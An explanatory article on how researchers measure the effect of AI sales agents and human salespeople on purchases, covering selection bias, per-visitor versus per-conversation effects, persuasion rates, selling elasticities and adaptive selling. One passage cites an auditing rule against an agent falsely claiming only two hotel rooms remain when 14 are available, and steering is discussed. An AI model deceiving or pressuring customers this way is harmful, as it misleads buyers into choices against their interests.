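# How much AI sales agents change what people buy, compared with human salespeople

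## What does it mean to say that a seller changed what someone bought?

An AI sales agent is software that talks with customers, by text or voice, to sell a company's products. The newer ones run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and do work that shop assistants and telephone sellers did before them. Marketing science, the field that measures how prices, advertising and salespeople affect sales, studies how much these agents change what people buy. Researchers report their findings in a few units that look alike but mean different things. For example, "8% more sales" can mean an increase across all visitors to a shop or only among the few who opened a chat, and these are effects of very different sizes.

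### Where people meet an AI seller

The most familiar setting is the chat window of an online shop. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) describes a typical set-up from a trial on 100 websites, with a chat button on every page and one greeting after 25 seconds on product pages. Tannenbaum runs the company that makes the agent on trial. The human counterpart is the live-chat associate, and 20 of the 100 sites already employed live-chat associates. Amazon's AI version, Alexa for Shopping, had more than 400 million users in a year, according to *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta’s Muse* (Constantin, 2026).

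On an outbound call, the company contacts the customer first. The agent works through a list of people, such as borrowers whose loans are up for renewal, as a telemarketer would. These calls are more intrusive because the customer did not ask for them, but they are also easier to study because the company knows exactly whom it tried to reach.

General chatbots such as ChatGPT or Meta's Muse work across many shops. No human job matches them exactly, though a broker or a well-informed friend comes closest. It is unclear how much people buy through these chatbots. Several retailers said customers were not buying much inside ChatGPT, according to The Daily Upside's *Amazon Retires Shopping Chatbot Rufus, Handing Role to Alexa Instead*. The chatbots' influence is also harder to observe because the purchase usually happens elsewhere. *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations*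 (Tannenbaum, 2026) examined 317 chatbot conversations and found 67 episodes about a purchase. In 52 of them, the chatbot suggested options, places to buy or preferences. In the 47 messages users sent afterwards, nobody reported buying, committing to buy or giving up the idea. Transcripts like these cannot be used to estimate persuasion because they do not show what the user decided.

### Buying at all, spending more, choosing something else

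Suppose someone visits a furniture site, considering buying a sofa. A seller might persuade them to buy when they would otherwise have bought nothing. If they were going to buy a sofa anyway, the seller might persuade them to add a footstool, or to choose a sofa from a different maker at the price they had planned to pay. The extra sale and the footstool both raise the site's revenue, but the switch of maker may leave it unchanged.

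Researchers measure whether people buy with the conversion rate, the share of visitors or people contacted who buy something. They measure spending with cart value, the average amount spent by those who buy. Multiplying the two gives sales per person. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports all three for an experiment with a shopping chatbot on a large international retail platform. About 7% of shoppers bought something, buyers spent $27.05 on average, and sales per shopper were $1.86.

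Average cart value can fall even when a seller increases total sales, because it leaves out people who bought nothing. Suppose 20 people would have spent $50 each without a seller, and a seller persuades five others, who would have bought nothing, to spend $25 each. The average drops from $50 to $45, although nobody spent less than they would have and the shop took in more money.

Neither measure shows that the buyer switched sofa makers. To detect that, a researcher has to record which product each person chose and which one the seller wanted them to choose. Steering means moving customers towards the product the seller prefers, whether or not total spending rises. It may harm the buyer, do no harm, or even help if the preferred sofa is the better one. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026), a test of simulated shopping agents, therefore distinguishes the product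 an agent selects from the benefit a person gets from it.

### Why keen buyers spoil the comparison

Companies often compare customers who used an assistant with customers who did not. Amazon said that shoppers who used Rufus, the predecessor of Alexa for Shopping, were 60% more likely to complete a purchase (Fortune, 2025). It later said that US users of Alexa for Shopping spent 40% more per order than non-users in the second quarter of 2026 (Retail Dive, 2026). Constantin gives 50% for the following quarter.

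These numbers are very weak evidence of what the assistant did. Someone who asks detailed questions about a coffee machine is probably closer to buying one than someone who is idly scrolling, with or without a chatbot. Statisticians call it selection bias when the people who choose to use something already differ from those who don't. Sensor Tower, a market-data firm, found that Rufus users were 2.74 times more likely to buy, and itself interpreted the gap as a sign of high intent to buy.

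People who use an AI assistant can differ greatly from those who don't. Yan, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Shopping with a Platform AI Assistant*, looked at 31 million users of Ctrip, China's largest online travel platform, of whom 6.1% had tried its AI assistant. Those users had spent 797 minutes logged in, compared with 355 for everyone else, and had made 150 searches, compared with 67. Yan and colleagues point out that this may be partly because heavy users come across the assistant's icon more often. Either way, the people who tried the assistant would book more travel than average even without it.

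Adjusting for browsing time and number of searches makes it fairer to compare shoppers who chat with a seller to those who don't. But the most important difference is how much each person already wanted to buy, which logs don't record. The resulting bias can also understate the seller's effect, because in some shops the people who open a chat may be the confused ones, who buy less than average.

Random assignment avoids this problem. If chance decides who is offered the agent, both groups get roughly the same mix of keen and idle visitors, and any difference in sales too big to be luck must come from the offer. In the 100-site trial, Tannenbaum had a computer scramble each visitor's browser identifier and use the result to pick the group, so that a returning visitor always saw the same version of the site. The sites first ran the measuring software for two months with no agent to check that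 groups treated identically also showed identical results, which they did on 98 of the 100 sites.

### Per visitor or per conversation

A shop owner wants to know the incremental effect, which is sales with the seller minus the sales that would have happened without one. Nobody can observe the same customer both with and without the agent, so the group without the agent is used to estimate the second number. Fortune reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors Rufus would bring in over $10 billion a year in "incremental" sales. That may be true, but the 60% figure cannot support it, because it includes no estimate of what Rufus users would have bought without Rufus.

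A hypothetical online shop has 200,000 visitors and randomly assigns half of them to a version of its site with an AI agent. Of those 100,000 visitors, 8% start a chat.

| Group | Visitors | Buyers | Conversion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agent | 100,000 | 2,000 | 2.00% |
| Agent offered | 100,000 | 2,160 | 2.16% |
| Agent offered, chatted | 8,000 | 800 | 10.00% |
| Agent offered, did not chat | 92,000 | 1,360 | 1.48% |

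The agent brought in 160 extra buyers, which raised the share of visitors who bought by 0.16 percentage points and the number of buyers by 8%. Researchers call the 0.16-point increase the intention-to-treat effect, a term from medical trials. It looks small because it is the average effect on everyone offered the agent, including the 92,000 people who ignored it. Whether the agent pays for itself depends on this effect.

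Of the 800 chatters who bought, 640 would have bought anyway. Comparing only the last two rows therefore overstates the agent's effect, because it attributes to the agent most of the nearly sevenfold difference in purchase rates between chatters and other visitors. If the agent had no influence on visitors who never chatted, all 160 extra sales came from the 8,000 who did. The agent then raised the chance of a sale per conversation from 8% to 10%, an increase of two percentage points, or a quarter.

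Dividing the 0.16-percentage-point lift in purchases by the 8% of visitors who chatted gives the agent's effect on those visitors, two percentage points. This holds only if the agent doesn't affect people who never chat, and a pop-up greeting that annoys some of them would break that assumption. Dividing the 8% relative lift by the share who chatted would wrongly suggest that the agent doubled purchases among chatters, because they start from a higher base. Tannenbaum makes a calculation of this type and labels it an illustration, not a causal effect.

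The shortcut works when chance also decides who gets exposed, but not when visitors decide for themselves whether to chat. In another experiment by Fang and colleagues, only about 40% of the customers assigned to AI-written marketing messages received one. The estimated lift was 1.6% across everyone assigned, which becomes 4% per recipient if the recipients were a random draw. The 1.6% estimate was too noisy to rule out zero.

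Researchers can also begin the experiment later in the visit, once a shopper has asked a question. Fang and colleagues tested a chatbot on about 44,600 shoppers who had just asked a question before buying, and randomly gave each one either an AI answer or an automatic notice that no service was available. Both groups include keen shoppers, so the comparison is fair. But the result applies to people with a question, and the effect would be much smaller if averaged over all the platform's visitors. A trial of two agents can also compare engaged customers directly if both agents sit behind the same button with the same greeting. The visitor then sends a first message before either agent has produced any text, so neither can affect who engages. Tannenbaum compares engaged customers directly for this reason. The argument fails if the chat windows look different, for instance when one shows a person's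 first name and the other an AI label.

### Elasticity

Companies rarely withdraw their whole sales force to measure its effect. Research on human selling therefore often estimates an elasticity, which measures how much sales change when a company slightly increases its existing selling effort. *New and Enduring Empirical Generalizations on Advertising Elasticity* (Sethuraman, Tellis and Briesch, 2011) defines advertising elasticity as the percentage change in a brand's current sales for a 1% change in advertising. Personal selling elasticity uses selling effort in place of advertising. With an elasticity of 0.34, 10% more selling effort increases sales by about 3.4%.

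The rule of thumb holds only for small changes. If the elasticity stays at 0.34, doubling the effort multiplies sales by 2 to the power 0.34, a gain of roughly 27%, not 34%. An elasticity also can't describe the effect of a shop going from no seller to one, because a percentage increase from zero is undefined. So an elasticity of 0.34 doesn't measure the same thing as a trial that finds 8% more buyers with an agent than without one. Selection bias can affect elasticities too, because companies tend to send more salespeople where they already expect to sell more.

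### The persuasion rate

To put very different messages on one scale, economists use the persuasion rate. It estimates, among the people a message reaches who would not otherwise have acted, the share it moves to act. DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2010), in *Persuasion*, calculate it like this, here with buying as the action:

> persuasion rate = (share buying in the treated group − share buying in the control group) / (difference in the share exposed) × 1 / (share who would not have bought anyway)

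The treated group is the one offered the message or the seller. Dividing by exposure turns an effect per person offered into an effect per person reached, and the last term excludes people who would have bought anyway. For the invented shop, the calculation is (0.0216 − 0.0200) / 0.08 × 1 / 0.98 = 0.0204, so the agent persuaded about 2% of the persuadable people it talked to.

The adjustment can make a large difference. DellaVigna and Gentzkow imagine a mailing that raises election turnout by only one percentage point. If 10% of the target group received it and 80% would have voted anyway, the persuasion rate is 0.01 / (0.1 × 0.2), or 50%.

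The choice of measure can also reverse a ranking. DellaVigna and Gentzkow describe an experiment in which a women's clothing retailer sent some customers 17 catalogues over eight months and others 12. The extra catalogues raised the number of purchases by 14% among occasional customers and 5% among frequent ones, so by that measure the occasional customers were easier to persuade. But the persuasion rate was higher among frequent customers, at 6.9% compared with 4.2%. The share who bought anything rose from 66.8% to 69.1% among frequent customers and from 33.9% to 36.7% among occasional ones. The frequent customers' gain was slightly smaller, but it gives a higher rate because far fewer of them were left to convince. Both rates are lower bounds, since nobody knows how many people opened the catalogues.

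Jun and Lee (2024), in *Learning the Effect of Persuasion via Difference-In-Differences*, treat persuasion rates as a refinement of the average effect on the people treated, not a substitute for it. A shop owner cares about the 160 extra buyers however many visitors would have bought anyway. The formula also assumes that the people reached are typical of the whole group. In the invented shop, 8% of the chatters would have bought anyway, against 2% of all visitors, so the true rate is 160 out of 7,360, or 2.2%. The error here is tiny and understates the agent's effect. It is more worrying in general, because *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* shows formally that the usual measure often overstates the causal rate. DellaVigna and Gentzkow also expect a seller's rate to vary with the quality of the message, the sender's incentives and what the audience already believes.

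### Informing and persuading

Despite its name, the persuasion rate counts every customer whose decision a seller changes, including one who buys a sofa after learning that it fits through the door. Informative selling changes a decision by telling the buyer something true and useful. Persuasive selling, in the narrower sense, changes it by other means, such as charm, repetition or urgency.

DellaVigna and Gentzkow make a related distinction between models in which a message changes beliefs and models in which it affects preferences directly. The difference matters for whether buyers gain. In the simplest belief-based model, with one fully rational listener, a persuasive message cannot leave the listener worse off, because someone who knows the seller's motives will discount what the seller says. If listeners reason imperfectly, or the message works through emotion, it can leave them worse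 off. A message that changes beliefs can also leave a customer worse informed. For example, one of the violations that Tannenbaum lists for the people auditing the agent's transcripts is a claim that only two hotel rooms are left when 14 are available.

A rise in sales does not show why people bought more. The chatbot that Fang and colleagues studied may have sold more because it answered questions in the shopper's own language, or because its polished replies made the platform seem more trustworthy. They say they cannot separate the two explanations with their data, and the platform did not give them the chat transcripts.

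Who responds to an advert can suggest whether it informed people or swayed them. In a study of television advertising for a new yogurt, which DellaVigna and Gentzkow review, one more advert a week had the same effect as a 10-cent price cut on households that had never bought the product. On households that had, the effect was a fifth of the size and statistically indistinguishable from zero. We would expect this difference if the adverts mainly told people something they didn't know. But newcomers might also be easier to sway, and Fang and colleagues leave both explanations open for the inexperienced shoppers in their own experiments.

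Buyers' behavior after the sale is a more direct check. Fang and colleagues track the share of orders that customers return and the share of ratings with four or five stars, reasoning that misled buyers should return more and rate lower. But some people who regret a purchase don't return it because of the trouble involved, and only some customers leave ratings. Neither measure can identify a buyer who is content with one sofa but would have been better off with another.

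## How much do human salespeople raise sales?

Researchers have mostly measured the effect of human selling with elasticities, and a common benchmark is 0.34. Albers, Mantrala and Sridhar (2010) calculated it in *Personal selling elasticities*, a meta-analysis that pooled 506 estimates from earlier studies, based on 88 sets of sales data. They included only estimates that related a measurable input, such as money spent on salespeople, to a measurable output, such as units sold.

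The estimated effect of selling effort was larger for products early in their life cycle, perhaps because buyers know less about new products. It was also larger in Europe than in the United States, and smaller in more recent studies. The estimates also depended on the researchers' methods, such as whether they compared many territories at one moment or followed the same ones over time, and whether they allowed for companies sending more salespeople to places where sales were already high. After adjusting for choices like these, Albers and colleagues put the mean estimate at about 0.31.

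*Dynamic and global drivers of salesperson effectiveness* (Claro, Ramos and Palmatier, 2023) did the same for studies from 2009 to 2021 and found a mean elasticity of 0.15, less than half the earlier figure. It used 307 estimates from 48 studies, covering about 24,000 salespeople. The predicted elasticity also fell over the period of the data, from 0.255 in 2007 to 0.112 in 2018.

### Did salespeople become less effective?

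Claro and colleagues think they did, for three reasons: customers can now look things up for themselves, digital channels have replaced many face-to-face meetings, and competition has increased. These reasons are plausible, but their statistical model doesn't test any of them. It uses one variable, the year each study's data were collected, to represent everything that changed over the period.

Some separate evidence supports the first explanation. *Effect of Live Chat on Traffic‐to‐Sales Conversion* (Sun, Chen and Fan, 2021) studied human live chat on Taobao, a Chinese online marketplace, and found that chat increased conversion more when the product page gave less information. If sellers matter most where buyers know little, they should matter less as buyers learn to find things out for themselves. However, chat also helped more with cheaper and better-rated products, which Sun and colleagues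 interpret as persuasion, so information is probably only part of what sellers provide.

The two meta-analyses also measured different things. Albers and colleagues looked at the size and activity of the sales force, while Claro and colleagues included training hours and how closely salespeople were connected to their coworkers. Doubling a salesperson's contacts inside the company is not the same as doubling their sales calls. But this difference can explain only part of the gap, because even the measures of individual salespeople averaged 0.18, compared with 0.12 for measures of teamwork, and 0.18 is still far below 0.34.

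A change in methods is harder to rule out. Some of the estimates that Claro and colleagues pooled were corrected for companies placing salespeople where sales were already high. These had a predicted elasticity of 0.031, compared with 0.172 for the rest. If researchers now make this correction more often, the average would fall even if salespeople were just as effective as before. The comparison of 0.34 with 0.15 doesn't account for this, unlike the decline from 2007 to 2018, which was calculated with the correction held constant.

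The two meta-analyses also conflict on how elasticity varies over a product's life cycle. Claro and colleagues found an elasticity of 0.183 for products late in their life cycle and −0.072 for early ones, the reverse of the earlier finding. The negative figure is hard to believe, because it would mean that extra selling effort generally reduces sales of new products. Both meta-analyses found that selling effort has less effect in the United States than elsewhere.

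### A drinks company's rule for placing salespeople

*Measuring the Effectiveness of Salespeople* (Jin and Lu, 2021), a Bank of Canada working paper, estimated what a company gains by putting a salesperson in a shop. It studied a Chinese manufacturer of chilled juice, yogurt and coffee that sold through 231 supermarkets. The company's salespeople wore the store's uniform and recommended its drinks to passing customers. They also tidied the freezers and dealt with stock close to its sell-by date.

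Two simple comparisons gave very different estimates. Adjusted only for city and month, revenue was about 2.6 times as high at stores with one salesperson as at stores with none, mostly because the company sent salespeople to its busiest stores. Comparing each store with itself over time gave an effect of less than 1%, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Jin and Lu suspect that this second comparison underestimates the effect, because the company may have sent salespeople to promising stores while their revenue was low.

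Jin and Lu addressed this problem by using the company's staffing rule. A store whose monthly revenue had been below a confidential threshold, T, got no salesperson. A store between T and 3T got one, and a store above 3T got two. Stores just above and just below a threshold have similar prospects but different chances of getting a salesperson. Jin and Lu predicted each store's staffing from whether it had crossed the threshold in each of the previous three months. They then estimated how revenue changed with the predicted staffing, adjusting for the store's past revenue.

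By this method, the first salesperson increased revenue by 16.2% and a second added a further 10.6%. The 95% confidence intervals, roughly 6% to 26% for the first and 2% to 19% for the second, overlap so much that this study alone is weak evidence that the second salesperson adds less. But *The Effect of Sales Assistance on Purchase Decisions* (Jain, Misra and Rudi, 2020) found a similar pattern in video recordings from a cosmetics chain, where a salesperson's help had less effect on customers who had already received more of it.

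Lower pay may explain part of the drop among the drinks sellers. When two sellers shared a store, each received 75% of the usual commission. They earned 19% less commission and worked about one day less a month than those who worked alone. Jin and Lu treat this explanation as tentative because they could not observe effort directly.

A second salesperson can add more revenue than a first even when the percentage increase is smaller. Taking the estimates at face value, a first salesperson at a store with revenue of T adds about 0.16T a month, while a second at a store with revenue of 3T adds about 0.32T. On average, salespeople brought in 4.14 times their pay in revenue, so the company breaks even on them if it keeps about a quarter of that revenue after all other costs.

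These figures measure the manufacturer's wholesale revenue, not the supermarket's total sales. A shopper who buys this company's juice instead of a rival's adds to the 16.2%, although the store may gain nothing. The manufacturer's own representatives also placed the stores' orders, so the data show drinks shipped, not drinks bought. Shipments and purchases can't differ much for long, because most of the products expire within two weeks. Some of the gain may also come from tidy freezers rather than from conversation with shoppers.

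### Shop floors, chat windows and phone calls

Musalem, Olivares and Schilkrut (2021), in *Retail in High Definition*, tried to separate the effect of conversation on sales from that of salespeople's other work. They analyzed video of customers visiting a women's clothing chain and estimated that 25% more staff would increase revenue by 16%. About half of that gain came from helping people who were searching, browsing or trying things on, and the rest came from other tasks, such as serving customers at the checkout.

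Dividing 16% by 25% gives an elasticity of roughly 0.64, nearly twice the benchmark of 0.34. The half of the effect that came from helping customers corresponds to about 0.32, close to the benchmark. The match is probably a coincidence, but it shows that the elasticity depends heavily on which parts of a shop worker's job count as selling. Helping customers made them more likely to buy and increased how much they spent.

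Human live chat is the closest counterpart to most AI sales agents. *Impact of Live Chat on Purchase in Electronic Markets* (Tan, Wang and Tan, 2019) studied chats between buyers and sellers on Alibaba. It found that chatting increased the probability of buying a tablet by about 16%, after adjusting for keener buyers being more likely to start a chat. Sellers with poor feedback scores gained more from chat than sellers with good ones, which suggests that a conversation can partly make up for a weak reputation.

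That result depends on how well the researchers' statistical adjustment accounts for who opens a chat. The data are also old and narrow, covering Apple and Samsung tablets from March to June 2013, according to INFORMS's *New Research Shows Live Chats Can Increase Sales by Nearly 16%* (2020). Because these products were familiar, buyers may have had more doubts about the seller than about the tablet.

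Outbound sales calls lose most of their potential effect because most people don't pick up. *The Effect of Personal Selling on Customer Conversion under Partial Compliance* (Shin, Chan and Kalwani, 2025) studied a US company that phoned patients to persuade them to have their medicines delivered. Only 15% to 17% answered. The study paired patients on the call list with similar patients whom the company had not called, relying on changes in the number of available callers that happened for unrelated reasons.

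The calls increased conversion by 6.5% to 6.9% across everyone the company tried to reach. Shin and colleagues estimate that the increase would have been 33% to 36% if everyone had answered. Elsewhere in the paper, they put the increase among people who answered at about 68%, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. The patients had already received an email, and some had also received a letter, so these figures measure what a call adds to other marketing.

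### How much better are the best salespeople?

Salespeople vary widely around the average. These differences are hard to measure in most companies because the best salespeople often get the best customers. *Workplace Knowledge Flows* (Sandvik, Saouma and colleagues, 2020) avoided this problem with an experiment in a call center that sold television, phone and internet packages. The company's system randomly assigned incoming calls to salespeople who were free, so they all had the same opportunities.

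In the experiment described in *Workplace Knowledge Flows*, researchers encouraged some sales agents to discuss their techniques with a randomly chosen partner in short, structured meetings. According to the published version, these agents' sales rose by more than 15% on average, and the gains lasted at least 20 weeks after the experiment ended. Agents paired with high performers improved the most. Other pairs received a bonus for increasing their joint sales, but their improvement disappeared when the experiment ended.

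This suggests that the best agents sold more partly because they knew something their coworkers could learn, not just because they worked harder. The gap between the best and average agents was probably large, since a few conversations raised an ordinary agent's sales by more than 10%, though this result doesn't measure the gap directly.

Studies of product training in department stores also show how much sellers differ. Staff who completed one short online module sold 69% more than those who completed none, according to INSEAD Knowledge, the business school's magazine. Much of that difference existed before the training. RetailWire's *Study shows training boosts sales* gives a gap of 46% in sales per hour, and reports that the researchers attributed half of it to differences between people who volunteer for training and those who don't. This suggests that the volunteers would have outsold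 their coworkers by roughly a fifth without the training.

*Does Online Training Work in Retail?* (2021) used data on more than 50,000 sales associates to track how their sales changed as they took more training modules. It estimated that each module raised sales by 1.8%. That is a useful gain for a short online course, but much smaller than the 69% gap in sales between associates who took a module and those who didn't.

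### Would selling elasticities shrink as advertising's did?

Going by the older averages, sales seem to respond much more to selling than to advertising. Sethuraman and colleagues pooled 872 estimates of advertising elasticity and found a mean of 0.12, about a third of the benchmark for selling. Even 0.12 may be far too high. Korkames, Stanley and Stremersch (2025), in *Meta-analysis of advertising effectiveness*, argue that earlier averages were inflated by publication bias, the tendency of researchers and journals to report statistically significant results and leave out the rest.

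Publication bias leaves a trace. A noisy study can reach statistical significance only if its estimate is large, while a precise study can do so with a small one. If insignificant results go missing, the noisy studies that remain will tend to report larger effects. Korkames and colleagues therefore fit this line to the estimates, giving precise ones more weight:

> reported elasticity = b₀ + b₁ × standard error + unexplained variation

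The standard error measures how noisy an estimate is, so b₀ is the elasticity we would expect from a perfectly precise study. Without publication bias, b₁ should be close to zero, but it was 1.90 for short-term advertising effects. The researchers calculate that it would be 2.34 if advertising had no effect and every published estimate were positive and significant.

| How the estimates are combined | Short-term elasticity | Long-term elasticity |
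|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Weighted by precision, with a limit on how much precise estimates dominate | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Weighted by precision, with no such limit | 0.004 | 0.05 |
| Also corrected for publication bias | 0.0008 | 0.03 |

Neither number in the last row is statistically distinguishable from zero. Most of the drop in the short-term estimate comes from giving precise studies more weight, before the correction for publication bias. This weighting is reasonable if all the studies measure roughly the same thing, but it lets a few very precise studies dominate the result. Effects might also be larger in noisy studies for reasons other than publication bias, for example if small campaigns are better targeted.

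Korkames and colleagues also ran a test that doesn't depend on the link between noise and effect size, and it also found too many significant results. When they averaged only the studies large enough to detect an effect reliably, they got 0.02 in the short term. They prefer a range of 0.003 to 0.10 depending on the circumstances, with values near the top only in very favorable cases, such as internet advertising for a growing entertainment product. They consider these lower numbers more consistent with randomized trials. The true average is therefore probably well below 0.12, though its exact value is uncertain.

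Correcting for publication bias would probably shrink selling elasticities too. The adjustment from 0.34 to 0.31 accounted for how studies measured selling, not for which results were published. Claro and colleagues' main model has no term for how noisy each estimate is. They did find smaller elasticities in published studies than in unpublished ones (0.124 compared with 0.243), the opposite of what we would expect if journals rejected weak results. But Korkames and colleagues found a slight difference in the same direction for advertising, alongside strong signs of bias. They suggest that researchers may discard weak results before submitting anything.

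Correcting for where companies send their salespeople also tends to lower the estimates. It lowered the estimate to 0.031 in Claro and colleagues' data. *Generalizations on the effectiveness of pharmaceutical promotional expenditures* (2008), a meta-analysis of drug marketing, found lower elasticities in studies that made this kind of correction. It also found that marketing to doctors, which includes visits from sales representatives, generally had higher elasticities than advertising to patients.

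But a lower estimate can be less accurate. In the drinks study, comparing each store with itself gave an effect near zero, while a more careful method gave 16.2%. The short-term advertising estimate fell to almost nothing, but selling elasticities seem unlikely to fall that far, because studies of individual shops, chats and calls keep finding sizeable effects. However, those studies may also be affected by publication bias. A reasonable guess is that the average elasticity is below 0.15 but above zero.

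The advertising research gives another reason to doubt that salespeople became less effective. Average advertising elasticities fell from one meta-analysis to the next, but Korkames and colleagues attribute the fall largely to better methods. The elasticities reported in the underlying studies had, if anything, risen slightly.

### Comparing these numbers with trials of AI agents

Most trials of AI sales agents compare a shop that has the agent with one that doesn't, and elasticities don't apply to that comparison. For example, a constant elasticity of 0.34 would imply that a shop with no salespeople sells nothing.

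In the drinks study, going from no salespeople to one increased revenue by 16.2%. Going from one to two doubled the selling effort and increased revenue by 10.6%, an elasticity of about 0.15. A trial that adds an AI agent to a shop with no sellers is like adding the first salesperson, so 16.2% is a fairer human comparison than an elasticity of 0.15 or 0.34.

The two percentages also need to cover the same people. The 16.2% is averaged over all of one manufacturer's revenue in a store. The similar figure for live chat covers only people who chatted, while the 6.5% to 6.9% for phone calls covers everyone on the call list, including the large majority who never answered.

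If each additional seller raises sales less than the one before, an AI agent should raise sales less in a shop that already has good human sellers than in one with none. A small gain in a well-staffed shop therefore wouldn't show that the agent sells worse than a person, because another person might have raised sales just as little.

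## What makes a salesperson effective, and what part does trust play?

The call-center experiment by Sandvik and colleagues suggested that good selling is at least partly a skill that people can learn. Marketing researchers' main candidate for that skill is adaptive selling, which means changing the sales approach during or between conversations to fit what the seller learns about the customer. Weitz, Sujan and Sujan (1986) built a theory of selling around it in *Knowledge, Motivation, and Adaptive Behavior*. The opposite is a canned pitch, which uses the same words for every customer, as a television advert must. Companies pay salespeople in large part because they can respond to the customer.

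### Adaptive selling, step by step

Suppose a couple walks into a mattress shop. The salesperson asks what they sleep on now, and learns that one of them wakes up with a sore back and that both regret their last mattress. She guesses that they are more worried about making a second mistake than about the price, so she explains the trial period and doesn't mention the weekend discount. Then she watches how they respond. If they ask about delivery dates, her guess was probably right. If one of them keeps turning over the price tags, she shows them a cheaper model.

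She also learns something for the next couple. Weitz and colleagues theorize that experienced salespeople remember types of customer and an approach that has worked with each, so they need fewer clues to know where to start. *Drivers of Sales Performance* (Verbeke, Dietz and Verwaal, 2010) likewise describes more effective salespeople as having richer categories for customers and situations.

However, adapting to each customer means taking time to ask questions, and a salesperson who improvises will sometimes do it badly. The theory therefore predicts that adapting helps most when customers differ a lot. If they all want roughly the same thing, a well-tested script might work just as well.

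The timing of a salesperson's push for commitment can matter a lot. Balducci, Marinova and Singh (2026) split recordings of 783 sales calls to potential business customers into 11,566 speaking turns and estimated how receptive the customer was at each turn. When callers made a more specific push for commitment, receptivity rose by about 12% early in the call but fell by about 81% late in the call. Counting only the number of pushes in each call could miss both effects. The 81% figure may overstate the harm, because callers might push harder when they are already losing the customer.

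### What the questionnaire measures

Most research on adaptive selling relies on questionnaires rather than recordings. The best-known is the ADAPTS scale from Spiro and Weitz's *Adaptive Selling* (1990), in which salespeople rate how strongly they agree with 16 statements about themselves. Some statements are about beliefs, such as whether each customer needs a different approach. Others are about whether the salesperson finds it easy to switch when an approach isn't working, or tries to understand how customers differ. Agreeing that they treat all buyers much the same lowers their score.

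The scale therefore measures how flexible salespeople think they are. It doesn't measure whether they read the customer correctly or whether the new approach was better than the old one, so a mattress seller who misjudges every couple but often changes tactics could still score highly.

*Adaptive Selling And Sales Performance* used this scale alongside a separate measure of versatility, and included retail salespeople, their managers and their customers. It notes that the belief in adaptability is popular but has had limited empirical support.

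### How strongly adapting goes with selling well

Verbeke and colleagues pooled 268 studies from 1982 to 2008, covering 79,747 salespeople, and found a correlation of 0.27 between adaptiveness and sales performance. If both follow a bell curve, this means that a salesperson who is more adaptive than average has about a 59% chance of performing better than average, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated.

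Four other characteristics had correlations of similar size. They included selling-related knowledge, including knowledge of products and customers, and role ambiguity, which means that salespeople are unsure what their job requires. Role ambiguity went with worse performance.

| Characteristic | Correlation with performance | Salespeople | Link with the other four held constant |
|---|---|---|---|
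| Selling-related knowledge | 0.28 | 29,910 | 0.16 |
| Adaptiveness | 0.27 | 14,547 | 0.12 |
| Role ambiguity | −0.25 | 27,832 | −0.20 |
| Mental ability | 0.23 | 1,928 | 0.10 |
| Engagement with work | 0.23 | 25,238 | 0.11 |

The last column differs from the published regression, where the coefficients simply repeat the raw correlations. That would be correct only if the five characteristics were unrelated. But adaptiveness had a correlation of 0.41 with mental ability, 0.32 with engagement and 0.30 with knowledge, so part of its apparent benefit may belong to them. The standard regression equations take this overlap into account:

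> correlation of characteristic i with performance = sum over all j of (coefficient of j × correlation between i and j)

The last column shows the results of solving them with the correlations that Verbeke and colleagues report. Together, the five characteristics explain about 17% of the variation in performance rather than the published 32%. These recalculated figures are rough because most of the correlations between characteristics come from only three or four studies each.

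Even the raw figure of 0.27 is uncertain, despite the large number of salespeople studied. Its 95% interval runs from 0.00 to 0.59. Verbeke and colleagues calculate that just 14 missing studies with no effect would make the average statistically insignificant, compared with 249 for role ambiguity.

Franke and Park (2006), in *Salesperson Adaptive Selling Behavior and Customer Orientation*, combined 155 samples totaling more than 31,000 salespeople. They compared adaptive selling with customer orientation, which means trying to meet the customer's needs instead of just pushing for a sale. After adjusting for gender and experience, adaptive selling predicted better performance on self-ratings, managers' ratings and objective measures, while customer orientation predicted only better self-ratings.

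The link between customer orientation and performance is weak in other work too. Jaramillo and colleagues (2007), in *A meta‐analysis of the relationship between sales orientation‐customer orientation*, found an average correlation of 0.14 across 16 studies. An average like this could miss a curved relationship. Homburg, Müller and Klarmann (2011), in *When Should the Customer Really Be King?*, found that sales performance rose with customer orientation up to a point and then fell. For example, a salesperson who spends an hour finding the ideal mattress for one couple may please them but lose two other sales.

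### Who judges the performance?

When salespeople rate both their adaptiveness and their performance, a confident person can score highly on both without selling more than anyone else. Managers' ratings avoid this problem, but managers may give higher ratings for helpfulness around the office, or assume that a clever salesperson must be a good one.

A meta-analysis of what predicts sales performance found that mental ability had a correlation of 0.40 with performance ratings but only 0.04 with objective sales. Age had a correlation of 0.26 with ratings and −0.06 with sales. The drive to achieve correlated more strongly with sales (0.41) than with ratings (0.25). A company that relied on ratings alone could therefore be quite wrong about which salespeople bring in revenue.

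This is especially worrying for adaptive selling, because people who adjust well to customers may also adjust well to their boss. Moser, Ebner and colleagues combined data from 35 samples of workers to study self-monitoring, the tendency to adjust one's behavior to the social situation. Its correlation with job performance was just 0.12, and even that seemed to come from self-monitors influencing their supervisors' ratings. The analysis covers jobs in general, so the problem may be larger or smaller in sales, where managers can check sales figures.

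Verbeke and colleagues found no significant difference in the link between adaptive selling and performance when performance was measured by self-ratings, managers' ratings or objective data. This agrees with Franke and Park's result and makes it less likely that flattering ratings explain the whole correlation. But the comparison was too imprecise to rule out a moderate difference. For selling-related knowledge, the link was stronger when managers rated performance than when salespeople rated themselves.

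The problem persists in more recent studies. Kerr and Marcos Cuevas (2023), in *Reclaiming the contingent nature of the determinants of salesperson performance*, analyzed 150 studies from 2009 to 2020 and found that how researchers measured performance significantly influenced the results. However, *Personal selling*, a dissertation with 547 usable questionnaires, found that self-reported performance did reflect how far salespeople met their quotas. Self-ratings are probably more trustworthy when salespeople have a clear target and know whether they hit it.

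### Does adapting cause the sales?

Sales records avoid the bias in ratings, but they don't show what caused the sales. Success could make salespeople more adaptive, since someone who sells a lot gains confidence and their manager may let them drop the script. Territory could also affect both adaptiveness and sales, because varied customers give a salesperson more reason to adapt and keen ones are easier to sell to.

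Franke and Park tried to test the direction of some of these relationships. Their models suggested, for example, that job satisfaction increases performance and not the reverse. But such models depend on assumptions about which variables could affect which, and can't rule out unmeasured causes.

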